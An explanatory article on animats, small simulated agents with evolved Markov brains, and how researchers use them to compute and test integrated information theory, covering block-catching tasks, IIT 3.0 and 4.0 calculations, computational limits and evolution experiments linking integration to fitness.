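# Simulated organisms with simple brains (animats) as tests of theories of consciousness and causal structure

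## What animats are and why consciousness researchers use them

An animat is a simulated creature, or occasionally a robot, with a few sensors, a few motors and a small network of units between them. The sensors respond to whatever is nearby, and the motors move the creature. Researchers have used animats since the 1980s to study learning, navigation and the evolution of behaviour. A smaller group uses them to study consciousness. Most of these researchers work on integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal organisation, and they want to know when that organisation arises and what it does. Animats suit this work because they are small. The whole brain may have eight units, each either on or off, so a computer can work out how every unit affects every other in every state the network can take, which nobody can do for the brain of a living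 animal.

### From robot tortoises to evolved agents

The idea of an animat predates the word. According to Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots*, W. Grey Walter designed and built his electromechanical "tortoises" in 1949. Walter worked at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, and his machines had a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and two vacuum tubes in place of neurons. They steered towards lamps and turned away from obstacles. Newspapers loved them, but *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* concludes that their theoretical interest was greater than their immediate influence.

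The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary carts whose light sensors drive their wheels directly, with no processing in between. A cart with each sensor wired to the wheel on its own side swerves away from a lamp, while a cart with the wires crossed speeds toward it. An onlooker will readily call the first cart timid and the second aggressive, though they differ only in which sensor connects to which wheel.

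Stewart Wilson introduced the word "animat" at a conference on genetic algorithms in 1985. In the version printed a year later, *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal* (Wilson, 1986), he argued that animals surviving in real environments exhibit the essence of intelligence. He reasoned that even very simple simulated animals should therefore yield some insight into intelligence, as long as the simulation keeps the animal's survival problems. In 1990 people from ethology, ecology, cybernetics, robotics and artificial intelligence met in Paris to pursue the idea, and Meyer and Wilson's *From Animals to Animats* contains the proceedings.

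Consciousness researchers now favour a task closely related to one that Randall Beer devised in the 1990s. Beer wanted to study "minimally cognitive behavior", the simplest behaviour that raises questions of real cognitive interest. He evolved agents with seven distance sensors, five internal neurons and two motors to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses how the best agent works. The agent scans back and forth beneath the falling object, narrowing its sweeps if the object is a circle and making a large sideways movement if it is a diamond. It scored 97% on 10,000 random trials.

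Beer's neurons are continuous, meaning their activity can take any value and changes smoothly over time. He analysed them with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state evolves. The animats in IIT research have on/off units instead, which makes the animats cruder but limits their brains to a finite number of states.

### The standard agent and its Markov brain

*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) sets out what has become the standard design. The animat has two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden units, which are neither sensors nor motors. All units are binary and update together once per time step. The program resets the sensors before each new input and the motors after each movement, so the sensors receive no feedback and the motors send none. Only the hidden units can store information between time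 steps.

The network is a Markov brain, an evolvable network of binary units whose wiring and logic are encoded in a genome. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes how logic gates connect these units. Each gate reads the states of a few units, looks up the combination in a table, and writes the result to one or more units. For example, a gate with two inputs and two outputs might switch its first output on when both inputs are on (AND) and its second when exactly one is (XOR). The tables can hold probabilities, but the 2014 animats used only fixed outcomes. In the older, binary versions of the software, a unit that receives output from several gates switches on if any of them sends a 1.

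"Markov" means that the next state of the network depends only on the present one. The network can still have memory, although its units have no built-in storage. *Flies as Ship Captains?* (2016), which used Markov brains to study how flies avoid collisions, points out that a unit turns off after firing, so the network must actively maintain any value it keeps. A unit can do this by feeding its own state back to itself, or several units can pass the value around a loop.

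The genome is a string of between 1,000 and 20,000 whole numbers, each from 0 to 255, which a program reads from left to right. Most of the genome does nothing. A gene, which encodes one logic gate, begins wherever 42 is followed by 213. The next two numbers set how many inputs and outputs the gate has, up to four of each. Eight more determine which units it reads from and writes to, and the numbers after that fill in its logic table. A random pair of numbers has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the start signal, so new gates seldom appear from scratch. Hintze and colleagues rejected a three-number signal because it would have made new gates even rarer.

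Evolution then runs as follows in the 2014 study. The population is 100 animats, and in generation zero none of them has any gates, hence no connections. Each animat plays 128 trials of its task, and its fitness *F* is the fraction it gets right. The program draws the next generation at random, with replacement, giving each animat a chance proportional to

*S* = 1.02^(128·*F*)

so that every additional correct trial multiplies the chance by 1.02. A perfect animat is about three and a half times as likely to reproduce as one that gets half its trials right. That is fairly gentle selection, and even the best animat may leave no offspring.

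The copies then mutate. Each number in the genome has a 0.5% chance of changing to a random value. There is a 2% chance that a stretch of 16 to 512 numbers is deleted, and a 5% chance that such a stretch is copied to another place in the genome. Duplication provides a spare copy of a working gate, which later mutations can alter while the original keeps functioning.

This continues for 60,000 generations. The researchers then pick one surviving animat and trace its ancestors back to generation zero. Reproduction is asexual, so the ancestors form a single line, and comparing their brains shows how causal structure changed as the animats improved. Albantakis and colleagues repeated the process 50 times for each task. Selection must continue throughout, because evolved networks deteriorate in fewer than 1,000 generations if selection becomes random.

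### The block-catching task

The world is a grid 16 units wide and 36 high, and a block that leaves on the left comes back on the right. The animat occupies three units of the bottom row. It has one sensor above its left unit and one above its right unit, with a one-unit blind spot between them. A sensor is on whenever part of a block is directly overhead, at any height. If only its left or right motor is on, the animat moves one unit in that direction; otherwise it stays put.

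Blocks come one at a time. Each falls one unit per step and also drifts one unit sideways, always in the same direction. After 36 steps it reaches the bottom, and the animat has caught it if the two overlap by at least one unit. Some sizes are for catching and others for avoiding. The 128 trials cover all 16 starting positions, both directions of drift and four slots for block size (a task with only two sizes uses each of them twice). Albantakis and colleagues used four versions:

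| Task | Catch | Avoid | What one sensor reading can reveal about size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | size 1 | size 3 | both sensors on means size 3 |
| 2 | size 1 | size 2 | nothing, since neither size can cover both sensors |
| 3 | sizes 1 and 4 | sizes 2 and 3 | both sensors on means size 3 or 4 |
| 4 | sizes 3 and 6 | sizes 4 and 5 | nothing, since every size can cover both sensors |

An animat that never moves, as in generation zero, catches 12 of the 64 small blocks in Task 1 by luck and misses 44 of the 64 large ones. This gives a baseline of 56 correct trials out of 128, or 44%.

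In Task 1, the animat can recognize the large block without memory, because that block turns both sensors on, but it needs memory to tell which way a block is moving. If a reading is written as two digits, left sensor first, a block of size 1 drifting right over a motionless animat produces 10, then 00 as it crosses the blind spot, then 01. The same block drifting left produces 01, 00, 10. The reading 10 occurs in both sequences, so the animat can't tell the block's direction from that reading alone. Even 10 followed by 00 is ambiguous, since the block may be over the blind spot or may have gone off to the left.

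Moving helps the animat tell which way a block is going. If the sensors read 10 and the animat then steps to the right, the reading stays at 10 if the block is also moving right and changes to 00 if it is moving left. The animat has to combine at least two time steps to use this difference, and because its sensors hold only the present reading, its hidden units must keep some information about the earlier one. Task 4 requires at least three steps of memory to sort the blocks by size. Experimenters can therefore adjust how much memory a task requires by changing only the blocks.

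### What the theory claims, and why the brains must be tiny

To analyse an evolved brain, researchers first compute its transition probability matrix, a table giving, for every state one can put the network into, the probability of each next state. Take a network of just two units, A and B, in which A becomes "A AND B" and B becomes "A XOR B". Its matrix is:

| Present state (A, B) | next 00 | next 01 | next 10 | next 11 |
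|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Left alone, this network soon settles into 00 or 01 and stays there, so an observer would see the same row of the table repeatedly. To fill in the other rows, researchers set the network to each state in turn and record what follows. This is why IIT researchers describe their analysis as causal, whereas most information measures are correlational. An animat with eight units has 256 states, so its matrix has 256 rows and 256 columns.

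IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated, starts from such a matrix. Its central claim is that consciousness is identical with a maximally irreducible cause-effect structure. The present state of a unit limits what the rest of the system could have been doing a moment ago and what it can do a moment from now. Units may jointly impose limits that they do not impose individually. All these irreducible causes and effects make up the cause-effect structure. If cutting the system at its weakest point would destroy some of that structure, the system is integrated, and its integrated information measures the loss. A set of units with more integrated information than any set overlapping it is a complex. According to IIT, a complex is conscious, and its cause-effect structure is what its experience is like. Whether a system is conscious does not depend on its behavior, according to the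 theory, and a network without loops has zero integrated information however well it plays.

The computation has to check every state, every candidate subsystem and every way of cutting those subsystems. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, notes that all three grow exponentially with the number of units. Four hidden units have 16 states and 15 possible combinations. Twenty units have about a million states, and a full matrix for them has about a trillion entries. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and if each is treated as a simple switch, they have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Exact results therefore come from very small networks, and any claim about a real brain rests on approximations or on generalising from small cases.

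Papers on IIT have always illustrated the theory with networks of three to six units, which theorists design to make a point. An animat's network evolves through selection for catching blocks, and the fitness formula doesn't reward integration, so if integration increases anyway, the increase is a finding. The Wisconsin group that develops IIT gives this sort of reason on its web page, Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Evolution*. The group wanted to know how the complexity of an environment affects the capacity to integrate information.

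### Three things that "testing a theory" can mean

It is easy to slide from there to saying that animats test a theory of consciousness. They can, in some senses of "test".

In the most modest sense, testing a theory on animats means checking that it is coherent and computable. Its definitions should yield answers for any fully specified system, and those answers should agree with one another. Many theories of consciousness are too vague about mechanism for anyone to apply them to an arbitrary network. Albantakis credits work on small models with prompting several revisions of IIT, including a new measure of information. If a theory proves incoherent, it cannot be right about people either. Passing the check shows only that the theory is consistent and precise enough that it could be right.

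Researchers can also use animats to test predictions about which structures arise. Before running their simulations, Albantakis and colleagues predicted that integration would increase as animats adapted, and would increase more in tasks that need more memory. The simulations could have contradicted these predictions, so this is an ordinary empirical test that uses simulated evolution instead of laboratory experiments. It tests a claim about integrated structure and the conditions that favour it, so someone who thinks IIT is wrong about consciousness can still accept all the paper's numerical results. The paper links these results to the evolution of consciousness only "to the extent that IIT is correct".

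Most readers will take testing the measure to mean checking that it tracks consciousness, so that integrated information is high where there is experience and absent where there is none. That requires an independent sign of which systems are conscious, to compare with the calculated values. In people, the usual sign is what they report. Albantakis, who has run many of the animat studies, holds that theories of consciousness can be validated only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. An animat only moves left, moves right or stays where it is, so it provides no such report.

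## How the causal structure of a small brain is computed

The calculation starts from a network's transition probability matrix and identifies one set of units, the complex, along with the causes and effects that those units specify for one another. Most of the calculation consists of testing hypothetical cuts, which replace the signal along some connections with noise. The size of the resulting change measures how much those connections matter.

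### Two units that copy each other

Suppose two units, A and B, each copy the other's previous state. With A's state written first, 00 leads to 00, 01 to 10, 10 to 01, and 11 to 11. If A is on and B is off, then A will be off and B on at the next step with probability 1.

Now cut the connection from A to B, so that B receives a random signal that is on half the time. The probability that B turns on falls from 1 to 1/2, and the loss in bits is

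log₂(1 ÷ ½) = log₂ 2 = 1

Cutting the connection from A to B also loses one bit of information about the past. With the connection intact, B being off means that A was off a moment ago, but after the cut, B's state gives no information about A. Cutting the connection from B to A likewise loses one bit about the past and one about the future. The pair is integrated because every way of separating the two units loses information.

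If A instead takes its state from outside the pair while B still copies A, the two form a one-way chain. Cutting the connection from A to B still loses one bit, but cutting from B to A loses nothing, because no signal travels that way. A system's value is the loss from its least damaging cut, so the chain's value is zero. This is why IIT requires a separate test in each direction. Under IIT, a unit is not part of a system if it cannot affect the rest of the system or the rest cannot affect it.

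### What each set of units specifies

In larger networks, units can also constrain other units jointly, so researchers examine every possible set of units. For each set, they compute two probability distributions, which IIT calls repertoires. Given the set's present state, the cause repertoire lists the probability of each possible earlier state, and the effect repertoire lists the probability of each possible next state.

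An example network in the 2014 study by Albantakis and colleagues contains an XOR gate, here called Z, which turns on when exactly one of two other units, X and Y, was on. If Z is on now, X and Y must have been in state 01 or 10. Z's cause repertoire therefore assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of these states and zero to 00 and 11. If Z's state were unknown, all four would have a probability of 1/4.

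Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, give the general formulas. For a set of units *x* and some other set *Z* that it might affect, the effect repertoire is

π(*Z* next | *x* now) = ∏ᵢ p(*Zᵢ* next | *x* now)

with one factor for each unit in *Z*. Units outside *x* receive independent random values in each factor. Otherwise a third unit that drives two members of *Z* would make them correlated, and the correlation would look like an effect of *x*. The cause repertoire multiplies over the units of *x* instead:

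π(*Z* before | *x* now) = (1/*K*) ∏ᵢ p(*Z* before | *xᵢ* now)

where *K* rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. All earlier states start out equally likely, including states that the animat never visits while playing.

A set of units counts as a mechanism only if it specifies something that its parts do not. To test this, researchers cut the set into parts, multiply the parts' separate repertoires together, and compare the product with the whole set's repertoire. IIT 3.0, the version behind most of the animat results, measures the difference by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved times the number of units whose state has to flip. Moving 0.25 of probability from state 110 to state 100 takes 0.25 of work, because one unit differs, while moving it from 110 to 001 takes 0.75,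 because all three differ.

The pair XY shows how the rest of the procedure goes. Suppose X is on and Y is off. Together they guarantee that Z will turn on, whereas either one alone leaves Z at even odds, so cutting the pair apart moves half the probability a distance of one, a loss of 0.5. The pair's irreducible effect on all three units at once is smaller, at 0.25. IIT keeps the larger value and discards the other, on the principle that a mechanism has one definite effect, and the units it concerns (here just Z) are the mechanism's effect purview. On the cause side, the pair's best value is 0.33. The mechanism's integrated information, written with a small φ, is the lesser of the two, 0.33. In one line:

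φ(*x*) = min over {cause, effect} of [ max over *Z* of ( min over cuts of *D*(π, π after the cut) ) ]

Starting from the innermost operation, the formula finds the least damaging cut for each purview. It then selects the purview whose least damaging cut does the most damage. It does this separately for causes and effects, and takes the smaller of the two values.

### The best block-catcher, one state at a time

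The best animat that Albantakis and colleagues evolved on Task 4 (catch sizes 3 and 6, avoid 4 and 5) got 125 of 128 trials right. Its brain has three hidden units, A, B and C, which all connect to one another. *A macro agent and its actions* analyses this brain when A and C are on, B is off, both sensors are off and the left motor is on. In the theory's notation, ABC is in state (1,0,1). The analysis holds the sensors and motors fixed as background.

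Three units can form seven sets. Five of these are mechanisms: A, B and C individually, and the pairs AC and BC. The pair AB and the full trio fail the test, one on the cause side and the other on the effect side.

The pair AB has an irreducible effect but no irreducible cause. A being on makes it certain that B will be on next, and B being off makes it 75% likely that C will be on. Together they make it certain that B and C will both be on, whereas the parts taken separately leave C uncertain. On the cause side, A's state constrains C's previous state, B's state constrains A's previous state, and multiplying these two distributions reproduces the pair's cause repertoire exactly. A mechanism needs both a cause and an effect, so the pair is scored by the lesser of the two values, which is zero.

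ABC has the reverse problem. Its three units together determine the next state of all three, but A alone determines the next state of B, and BC determines the next states of A and C. Cutting A from BC therefore loses nothing on the effect side.

Albantakis and colleagues count A and BC among the five surviving mechanisms, even though they seem redundant. AC alone determines the next state of A, B and C, so an outside investigator who knew AC could deduce everything that A or BC specifies about the future. They argue that a deduction needs something to carry it out, and that the brain itself has information about B alone only if it contains a mechanism that specifies B alone. This argument matters because if the aim were only to predict what the brain does next, the transition matrix would be enough and there would be no reason to count mechanisms.

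The 2014 study had already analysed the same brain with its hidden units in the same state (A and C on, B off), but with the right sensor and right motor on. It found the same five mechanisms. There, AC specifies that the hidden units will stay in state (1,0,1). Albantakis and colleagues suggest reading this as "keep going right", but note that this is an outside observer's interpretation. With both sensors off, B turns on instead. The same mechanisms specify different things in the two analyses because the sensors provide a different background.

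### Cutting the whole system and drawing its border

Once researchers have a set's cause-effect structure, with a φ value for each mechanism, they ask whether that structure belongs to one system or to several that happen to sit side by side. IIT 3.0 makes a one-way cut through the whole set, recomputes every mechanism, and measures how far the structure has changed:

Φ(*s*) = min over system cuts of *D*(*C*(*s*), *C*(*s*) after the cut)

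Here *s* is the present state and *C*(*s*) is the cause-effect structure. The distance *D* is an extended earth mover's distance that moves φ values instead of probabilities. If a mechanism disappears after the cut, all of its φ moves to a "null" mechanism that specifies nothing.

In the two-unit loop, each unit is a mechanism with φ = 0.5, because cutting it off turns a state that was certain into even odds. The pair AB adds nothing, so it is excluded. Cutting the connection from A to B destroys both mechanisms, since A loses its effect and B loses its cause. Each mechanism's cause and effect are each 0.5 from the null mechanism, a total distance of 1, so Φ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The same value appears in larger simple loops. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* computed IIT 3.0 values for 2,032 random networks and treated those with a peak Φ of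 exactly 1 as a separate class because they typically contained a one-way loop.

An animat's sensors and motors always fall outside its complex. Sensors receive no feedback and motors send none, so in any set that includes one of them, connections between that unit and the rest run only one way. A cut in the other direction changes nothing, so the set's Φ is zero. The complex of a standard animat can therefore contain at most the four hidden units. *A macro agent and its actions* points out the odd consequence that the animat's sensors and motors technically belong to its environment.

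Several overlapping sets of hidden units may still have positive Φ. In a hypothetical brain from the 2014 study, three of the four hidden units together have a Φ of 0.92, and all four together have a lower but still positive Φ. Under IIT's exclusion rule, the set with the highest Φ is the complex, and no set that overlaps it counts as one. The fourth unit still influences the others, but the calculation treats it as background.

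The rule of choosing the maximum comes from the theory's claims about experience. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, hold that every experience is definite, containing what it contains and "neither less nor more", and infer that whatever supports an experience must also have a definite border. A network's wiring does not require this rule, so someone could accept every Φ value in the example and still regard the four-unit set as a valid system with somewhat lower integration.

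Because of the border, animat studies report two counts: the mechanisms in the whole brain, and only those within the complex. Sensors have no causes within the brain and motors have no effects within it, so neither can be a mechanism or part of one. A brain with four hidden units can therefore have at most 2⁴ − 1 = 15 mechanisms. The hypothetical brain has six, four of them within its complex. A purely feed-forward brain can have many mechanisms in the whole brain, but it always has zero within a complex.

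### What IIT 4.0 changed

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, replaced much of this arithmetic and also changed the order of the steps. The earth mover's distance compares whole distributions. The new measure, called the intrinsic difference, first picks out one particular state. On the effect side, the intrinsic information that a system in state *s* specifies about a possible next state *s̄* is

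ii(*s*, *s̄*) = p(*s̄* | *s*) · log₂ [ p(*s̄* | *s*) ÷ p(*s̄*) ]

where p(*s̄*) is the average probability of reaching *s̄* from all possible present states. The system's effect is the *s̄* that makes this number largest. The logarithm measures how much the present state raises the probability above chance. The factor in front, called selectivity, reduces the result when probability is spread over several outcomes. On the cause side, the logarithm measures how much a possible earlier state raises the probability of the present one, and the factor in front is the probability of that earlier state given the present.

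For the two-unit loop in state 10, the next state 01 has a probability of 1, compared with an average of 1/4, so its intrinsic information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. A single connection that copies perfectly has intrinsic information of 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. One that copies correctly only three times in four has 0.75 × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.44, which is less than half as much.

IIT 4.0 also finds complexes differently. It no longer computes all the mechanisms before deciding whether a set of units is one system. It takes the system's single cause state and single effect state and asks how much a cut θ reduces their support. On the effect side, where *s*′ is the effect state, the loss is

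φₑ(θ) = p(*s*′ | *s*) · log₂ [ p(*s*′ | *s*) ÷ p_θ(*s*′ | *s*) ]

with any negative value set to zero. The system's integrated information, written φₛ, is the lesser of the cause loss and the effect loss at the weakest cut. To find that cut, the new version divides each loss by the largest loss that any network could suffer from the same cut. Without this correction, the search would tend to pick cuts that sever very few connections, such as those that split off a single unit, and miss a natural fault line between two large groups.

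With this correction, cutting one connection in the two-unit loop ties with cutting both, because the first loses 1 out of a possible 1 and the second loses 2 out of a possible 2. The published rule for ties selects the cut with the larger uncorrected loss, so the loop's final score is φₛ = 2, even though a single cut loses only one bit.

The exclusion rule now compares φₛ values. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, three noisy units together have a φₛ of 0.13, a pair of them has 0.17, and one member of that pair has 0.04 by itself, so the pair is the complex.

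Only then does IIT 4.0 unfold the structure. It calls a mechanism together with its cause and effect a distinction, where IIT 3.0 spoke of a concept, and keeps only distinctions that agree with the cause and effect states of the system as a whole. It also adds relations. Two or more distinctions are related if their causes or effects concern the same units in the same states, and a single distinction can have a relation between its own cause and effect. IIT 3.0 captured such overlaps only indirectly, through the distances between repertoires. Φ is now simply a sum:

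Φ = Σφ (distinctions) + Σφ (relations)

In the loop, A and B each give one distinction worth 1. A's cause and effect are both about B being on, and B's are both about A being off, so each distinction has a relation with itself, also worth 1. A's purview and B's share no unit, so no relation links the two distinctions, and the total is 4.

| | IIT 3.0 | IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of difference | earth mover's distance between whole distributions | intrinsic difference for one selected state |
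| Quantity that picks out the complex | Φ, the change in the whole structure after a cut | φₛ, the loss of support for the system's cause and effect states |
| Meaning of Φ | distance between the intact and the cut structure | sum over distinctions and relations |
| Two-unit copying loop | Φ = 1 | φₛ = 2, Φ = 4 |

A less visible change is in how units outside the candidate system are treated. The 2022 preprint of the 2023 paper, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues), still held these units fixed in their present state, as IIT 3.0 had. The published method holds them fixed only for effects. For causes, it calculates which of their earlier states are compatible with the present. This matters for animats because a sensor that is off now may well have been on a moment ago.

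The 2014 evolution study used IIT 3.0 with its own MATLAB code, and the 2020 analysis of the best block-catcher used standard IIT 3.0 software settings. No scaling factor converts their Φ values into IIT 4.0 values, which have to be recomputed from the transition matrices. A version number may not be enough to tell what a study computed. *Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) used a development copy of the software already labelled "iit-4.0", but measured differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older and more common measure that the finished IIT 4.0 does not use.

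### One value for each state, and then an average

All these quantities are computed for a network in one particular state. Mayner (2023) explains in the doctoral dissertation *Integrated Information Theory* that the forerunners of IIT averaged over many states, whereas integrated information has a value for each state. IIT uses single states because it is meant to explain experience, which occurs while the brain is in one state. Only an outside observer could compile an average over states.

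To compare animats, researchers need a single value of each measure. In the 2014 study, they computed each measure for every state the brain entered during its 128 trials, then averaged the results, weighted by how often each state occurred. For the best Task 4 animat, the average Φ was 1.13. Its complex contained all three hidden units in some states and only two in others, so the average combines structures of different sizes. For a rough comparison, the random three-unit networks in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* had a mean Φ of 0.015, also under IIT 3.0. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* applies the same kind of weighting outside animat research, using IIT 4.0.

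The average therefore depends on the environment as well as the brain. Two animats with identical transition matrices can have different averages if their tasks lead them through different states. The average reasonably describes how integrated an animat is over its life, but IIT does not assign an experience to an average.

### Why the brains stay small

A network of *n* binary units has 2ⁿ states and 2ⁿ − 1 sets of units that might be mechanisms. Each of these sets may have its cause or its effect in any of 2ⁿ − 1 purviews, and each combination has its own cuts to try. With four units there are 15 × 15 × 2 = 450 combinations of mechanism, purview and direction, and with ten there are more than two million. The system-level search comes on top of that:

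| Units | States | Possible mechanisms | One-way system cuts (IIT 3.0) | System partitions (IIT 4.0) | Most relations possible (IIT 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 54 | 127 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 306 | 32,767 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 30 | 1,863 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,022 | about 49 million | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

The numbers in the partition column are so large because IIT 4.0 allows any number of parts and lets each part lose its inputs, its outputs or both (some of these choices sever the same connections). The last column uses the upper bound in the 2022 preprint, 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1. Albantakis and colleagues also give a formula for the summed φ of all relations, so researchers don't have to list the relations individually. The other searches have no general shortcut, and researchers must repeat them for every candidate system and every state. In the 2014 study,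 they did this for a brain from every 512th generation of 50 lineages, a total of 5,900 brains for each task.

Most researchers now use PyPhi, an open-source Python package that Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) introduced as a reference implementation of integrated information theory (IIT). It takes a transition matrix and a state and returns the cause-effect structure. The original version handled only binary units, which suits Markov brains. *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* extends it to units with more than two states. According to Mayner, PyPhi also helped researchers develop IIT 4.0 by letting them try out ideas on small networks.

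The random-network study, which covered 61,224 states but stopped at six units, gives a fair idea of PyPhi's practical range. With more units, researchers need special knowledge of the network. When Albantakis and colleagues rebuilt the best block-catcher from simple logic gates, its hidden units became 43 smaller ones, which have nearly nine trillion subsets, too many for PyPhi to search. The team got an answer because the wiring was sparse and modular. Units that share no inputs or share no outputs cannot form a joint mechanism, and a set of units can have positive Φ only if every unit in it can reach every other by some path. The team could therefore dismiss most candidates without calculating anything, but they could not rule out that some smaller group among the 43 had a higher Φ than the whole.

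## Evolution experiments: does integration grow as agents adapt?

In experiments that evolved animats to cross mazes, catch blocks and move between rooms in groups, average integrated information usually rose with performance, most clearly when the task needed memory. But many animats did very well with no integration at all, and the maze and block-catching studies measured integration differently.

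### The maze experiments

In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved animats to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with one randomly placed door. Each animat has six sensors, four hidden units and two motors. Three sensors detect walls in front of it and two detect walls at its sides. The sixth works only in a doorway, where it turns on if the next door is to the right. The signal disappears when the animat leaves the doorway, so the animat needs one bit of memory to use it.

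The team ran evolution 64 times, with 300 animats per generation for 50,000 generations, and scored the results on ten mazes that were new to the animats. The best run reached 88% of the maximum score, which is close to the practical limit. The gates in these brains are slightly random, so even a controller that the researchers wrote by hand scored only 93%. The best brain stores the doorway signal in one hidden unit that feeds back to itself, and the state of that unit determines whether the animat goes left or right at the next wall. Knocking out the other three hidden units didn't change fitness.

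Their measure of integrated information predates IIT 3.0. It compares what the parts of a network reveal about their own past with what the whole network reveals:

Σᵢ H(*Pᵢ* before | *Pᵢ* after) − H(*X* before | *X* after)

Here *X* is the whole network, the *Pᵢ* are its parts, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The calculation first finds the division into parts that makes this difference smallest, after correcting for the size of the parts, and then finds the set of units with the highest value.

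The measure takes its probabilities from the states that the animat passes through in the maze, whereas IIT 3.0 starts by treating all earlier states as equally likely. This difference can greatly change the result, even when the wiring is the same. For example, if two units copy each other and all four of their joint states are equally common, each unit's current state gives no information about its own previous state, but the two current states together determine both previous states, so the measure is 2 bits. If the same pair only alternates between 10 and 01, each unit's current state determines its own previous state, so the measure is zero.

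Edlund's team compared six measures, using one value per run, from generation 49,000. Integrated information had the strongest rank correlation with fitness, 0.937. A rank correlation is 1 if sorting the runs by either quantity gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) calls integrated information the clear winner.

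Some of this correlation arises because the runs split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. No animat can exceed 70% of the maximum without using the doorway signal, which all the high-scoring runs used and only one low-scoring run did. Any measure that separated these groups would correlate well with fitness, though the separation alone could not produce a correlation as high as 0.937.

In the maze animats, according to Edlund and colleagues, the complex usually contained only sensors and motors, and sometimes the memory unit. In the standard block-catching animat, sensors and motors can never belong to the complex. So the maze result seems to be largely about how closely sensing and moving depend on each other, and is less informative about integration among hidden units.

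### A rising minimum

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations each. The correlation between integration and fitness across runs was 0.79, still positive but weaker than the original figure. They also calculated the correlation over time within each run's line of ancestors. These correlations averaged 0.69 but varied widely (variance 0.24).

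A plot of integrated information against fitness helps to explain why. The points had a sharp lower edge that rose with fitness but no visible upper edge, so equally fit animats could have very different amounts of integrated information. The three other measures in the study behaved similarly. Joshi and colleagues conclude that each level of fitness requires a minimum complexity, which rises with fitness. Animats can exceed this minimum because extra processing carries no penalty in the simulation, whereas in a living animal it would use energy.

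The minimum level of integration can rise with fitness while the average hardly changes, if many low-scoring animats already have plenty. The average can also rise when some excellent animats have no integration, provided that most of the others gain some. Only the minimum bears on whether integration is *necessary* for doing well, because a single high-scoring animat without integration would refute that claim while barely affecting the average.

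The lower edge also describes only the brains that happened to evolve. The researchers sampled each line every thousand generations, about 7,600 brains in all, and found none below the edge, but that doesn't prove that no such brain could exist. One useful check is a near-optimal animat, named Einstein, that they designed by hand. Its integrated information was 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its fitness. But they designed it to cross mazes well, and someone trying to keep integration low might have reached a lower value.

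### Four block-catching tasks

In their 2014 block-catching study, Albantakis and colleagues varied the task to test when integration becomes useful. They predicted that memory demand drives integration, so integration should grow least in Task 1 and most in Task 4, with Tasks 2 and 3 in between. The table gives the results for their 50 lines per task, with integration measured by IIT 3.0's Φ.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
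|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean final fitness | 94.2% | 94.0% | 82.9% | 79.5% |
| Mean rank correlation of Φ with fitness | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Mean rank correlation of number of mechanisms with fitness | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Lines in which measures of the complex rose significantly with fitness | 12 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Lines with perfect final fitness | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
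| Perfect lines with Φ = 0 | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| Best fitness with Φ = 0 | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 89.8% |

The correlations follow the predicted order. They are averages of correlations within single lines over time, so they are best compared with the 0.69 from the maze, although that figure uses the older measure. Edlund's 0.937 is less suitable because it compares separate runs. The correlation in Task 1 is very weak, at 0.11. In 38 of that task's 50 lines, the measures of the complex did not rise significantly with fitness.

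Tasks that need more memory also tend to be harder, but two comparisons suggest that memory, rather than difficulty, explains the pattern. Tasks 1 and 2 were equally hard, with the same mean fitness, but Task 2 needs memory to judge a block's size. Average Φ was higher in Task 2 (p = 0.019), and so was the number of mechanisms in the whole brain (p < 0.001). Task 3 was much harder than Task 2 but needs about as much memory, and its correlations for Φ were similar.

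Animats that evolved in Task 4 had higher average Φ than those in Task 1, even though they performed worse. Poor performers tend to have simpler brains, so the researchers also compared Task 1 with the seven fittest lines of Task 4, whose mean fitness matched Task 1's, and found a larger difference in Φ.

The studies described here include a direct repetition of only the maze experiment. Both evolution studies are still cited, for example in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026).

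### Perfect animats with no integration

Of the 13 lines that solved Task 1 perfectly, seven had a final Φ of zero. Their brains all had the same working wiring, with two hidden units that each fed back to themselves but formed no loop with each other. This feedback gave them memory but no integration under IIT 3.0, because a single unit can't be cut into parts. The other six perfect lines had loops between hidden units.

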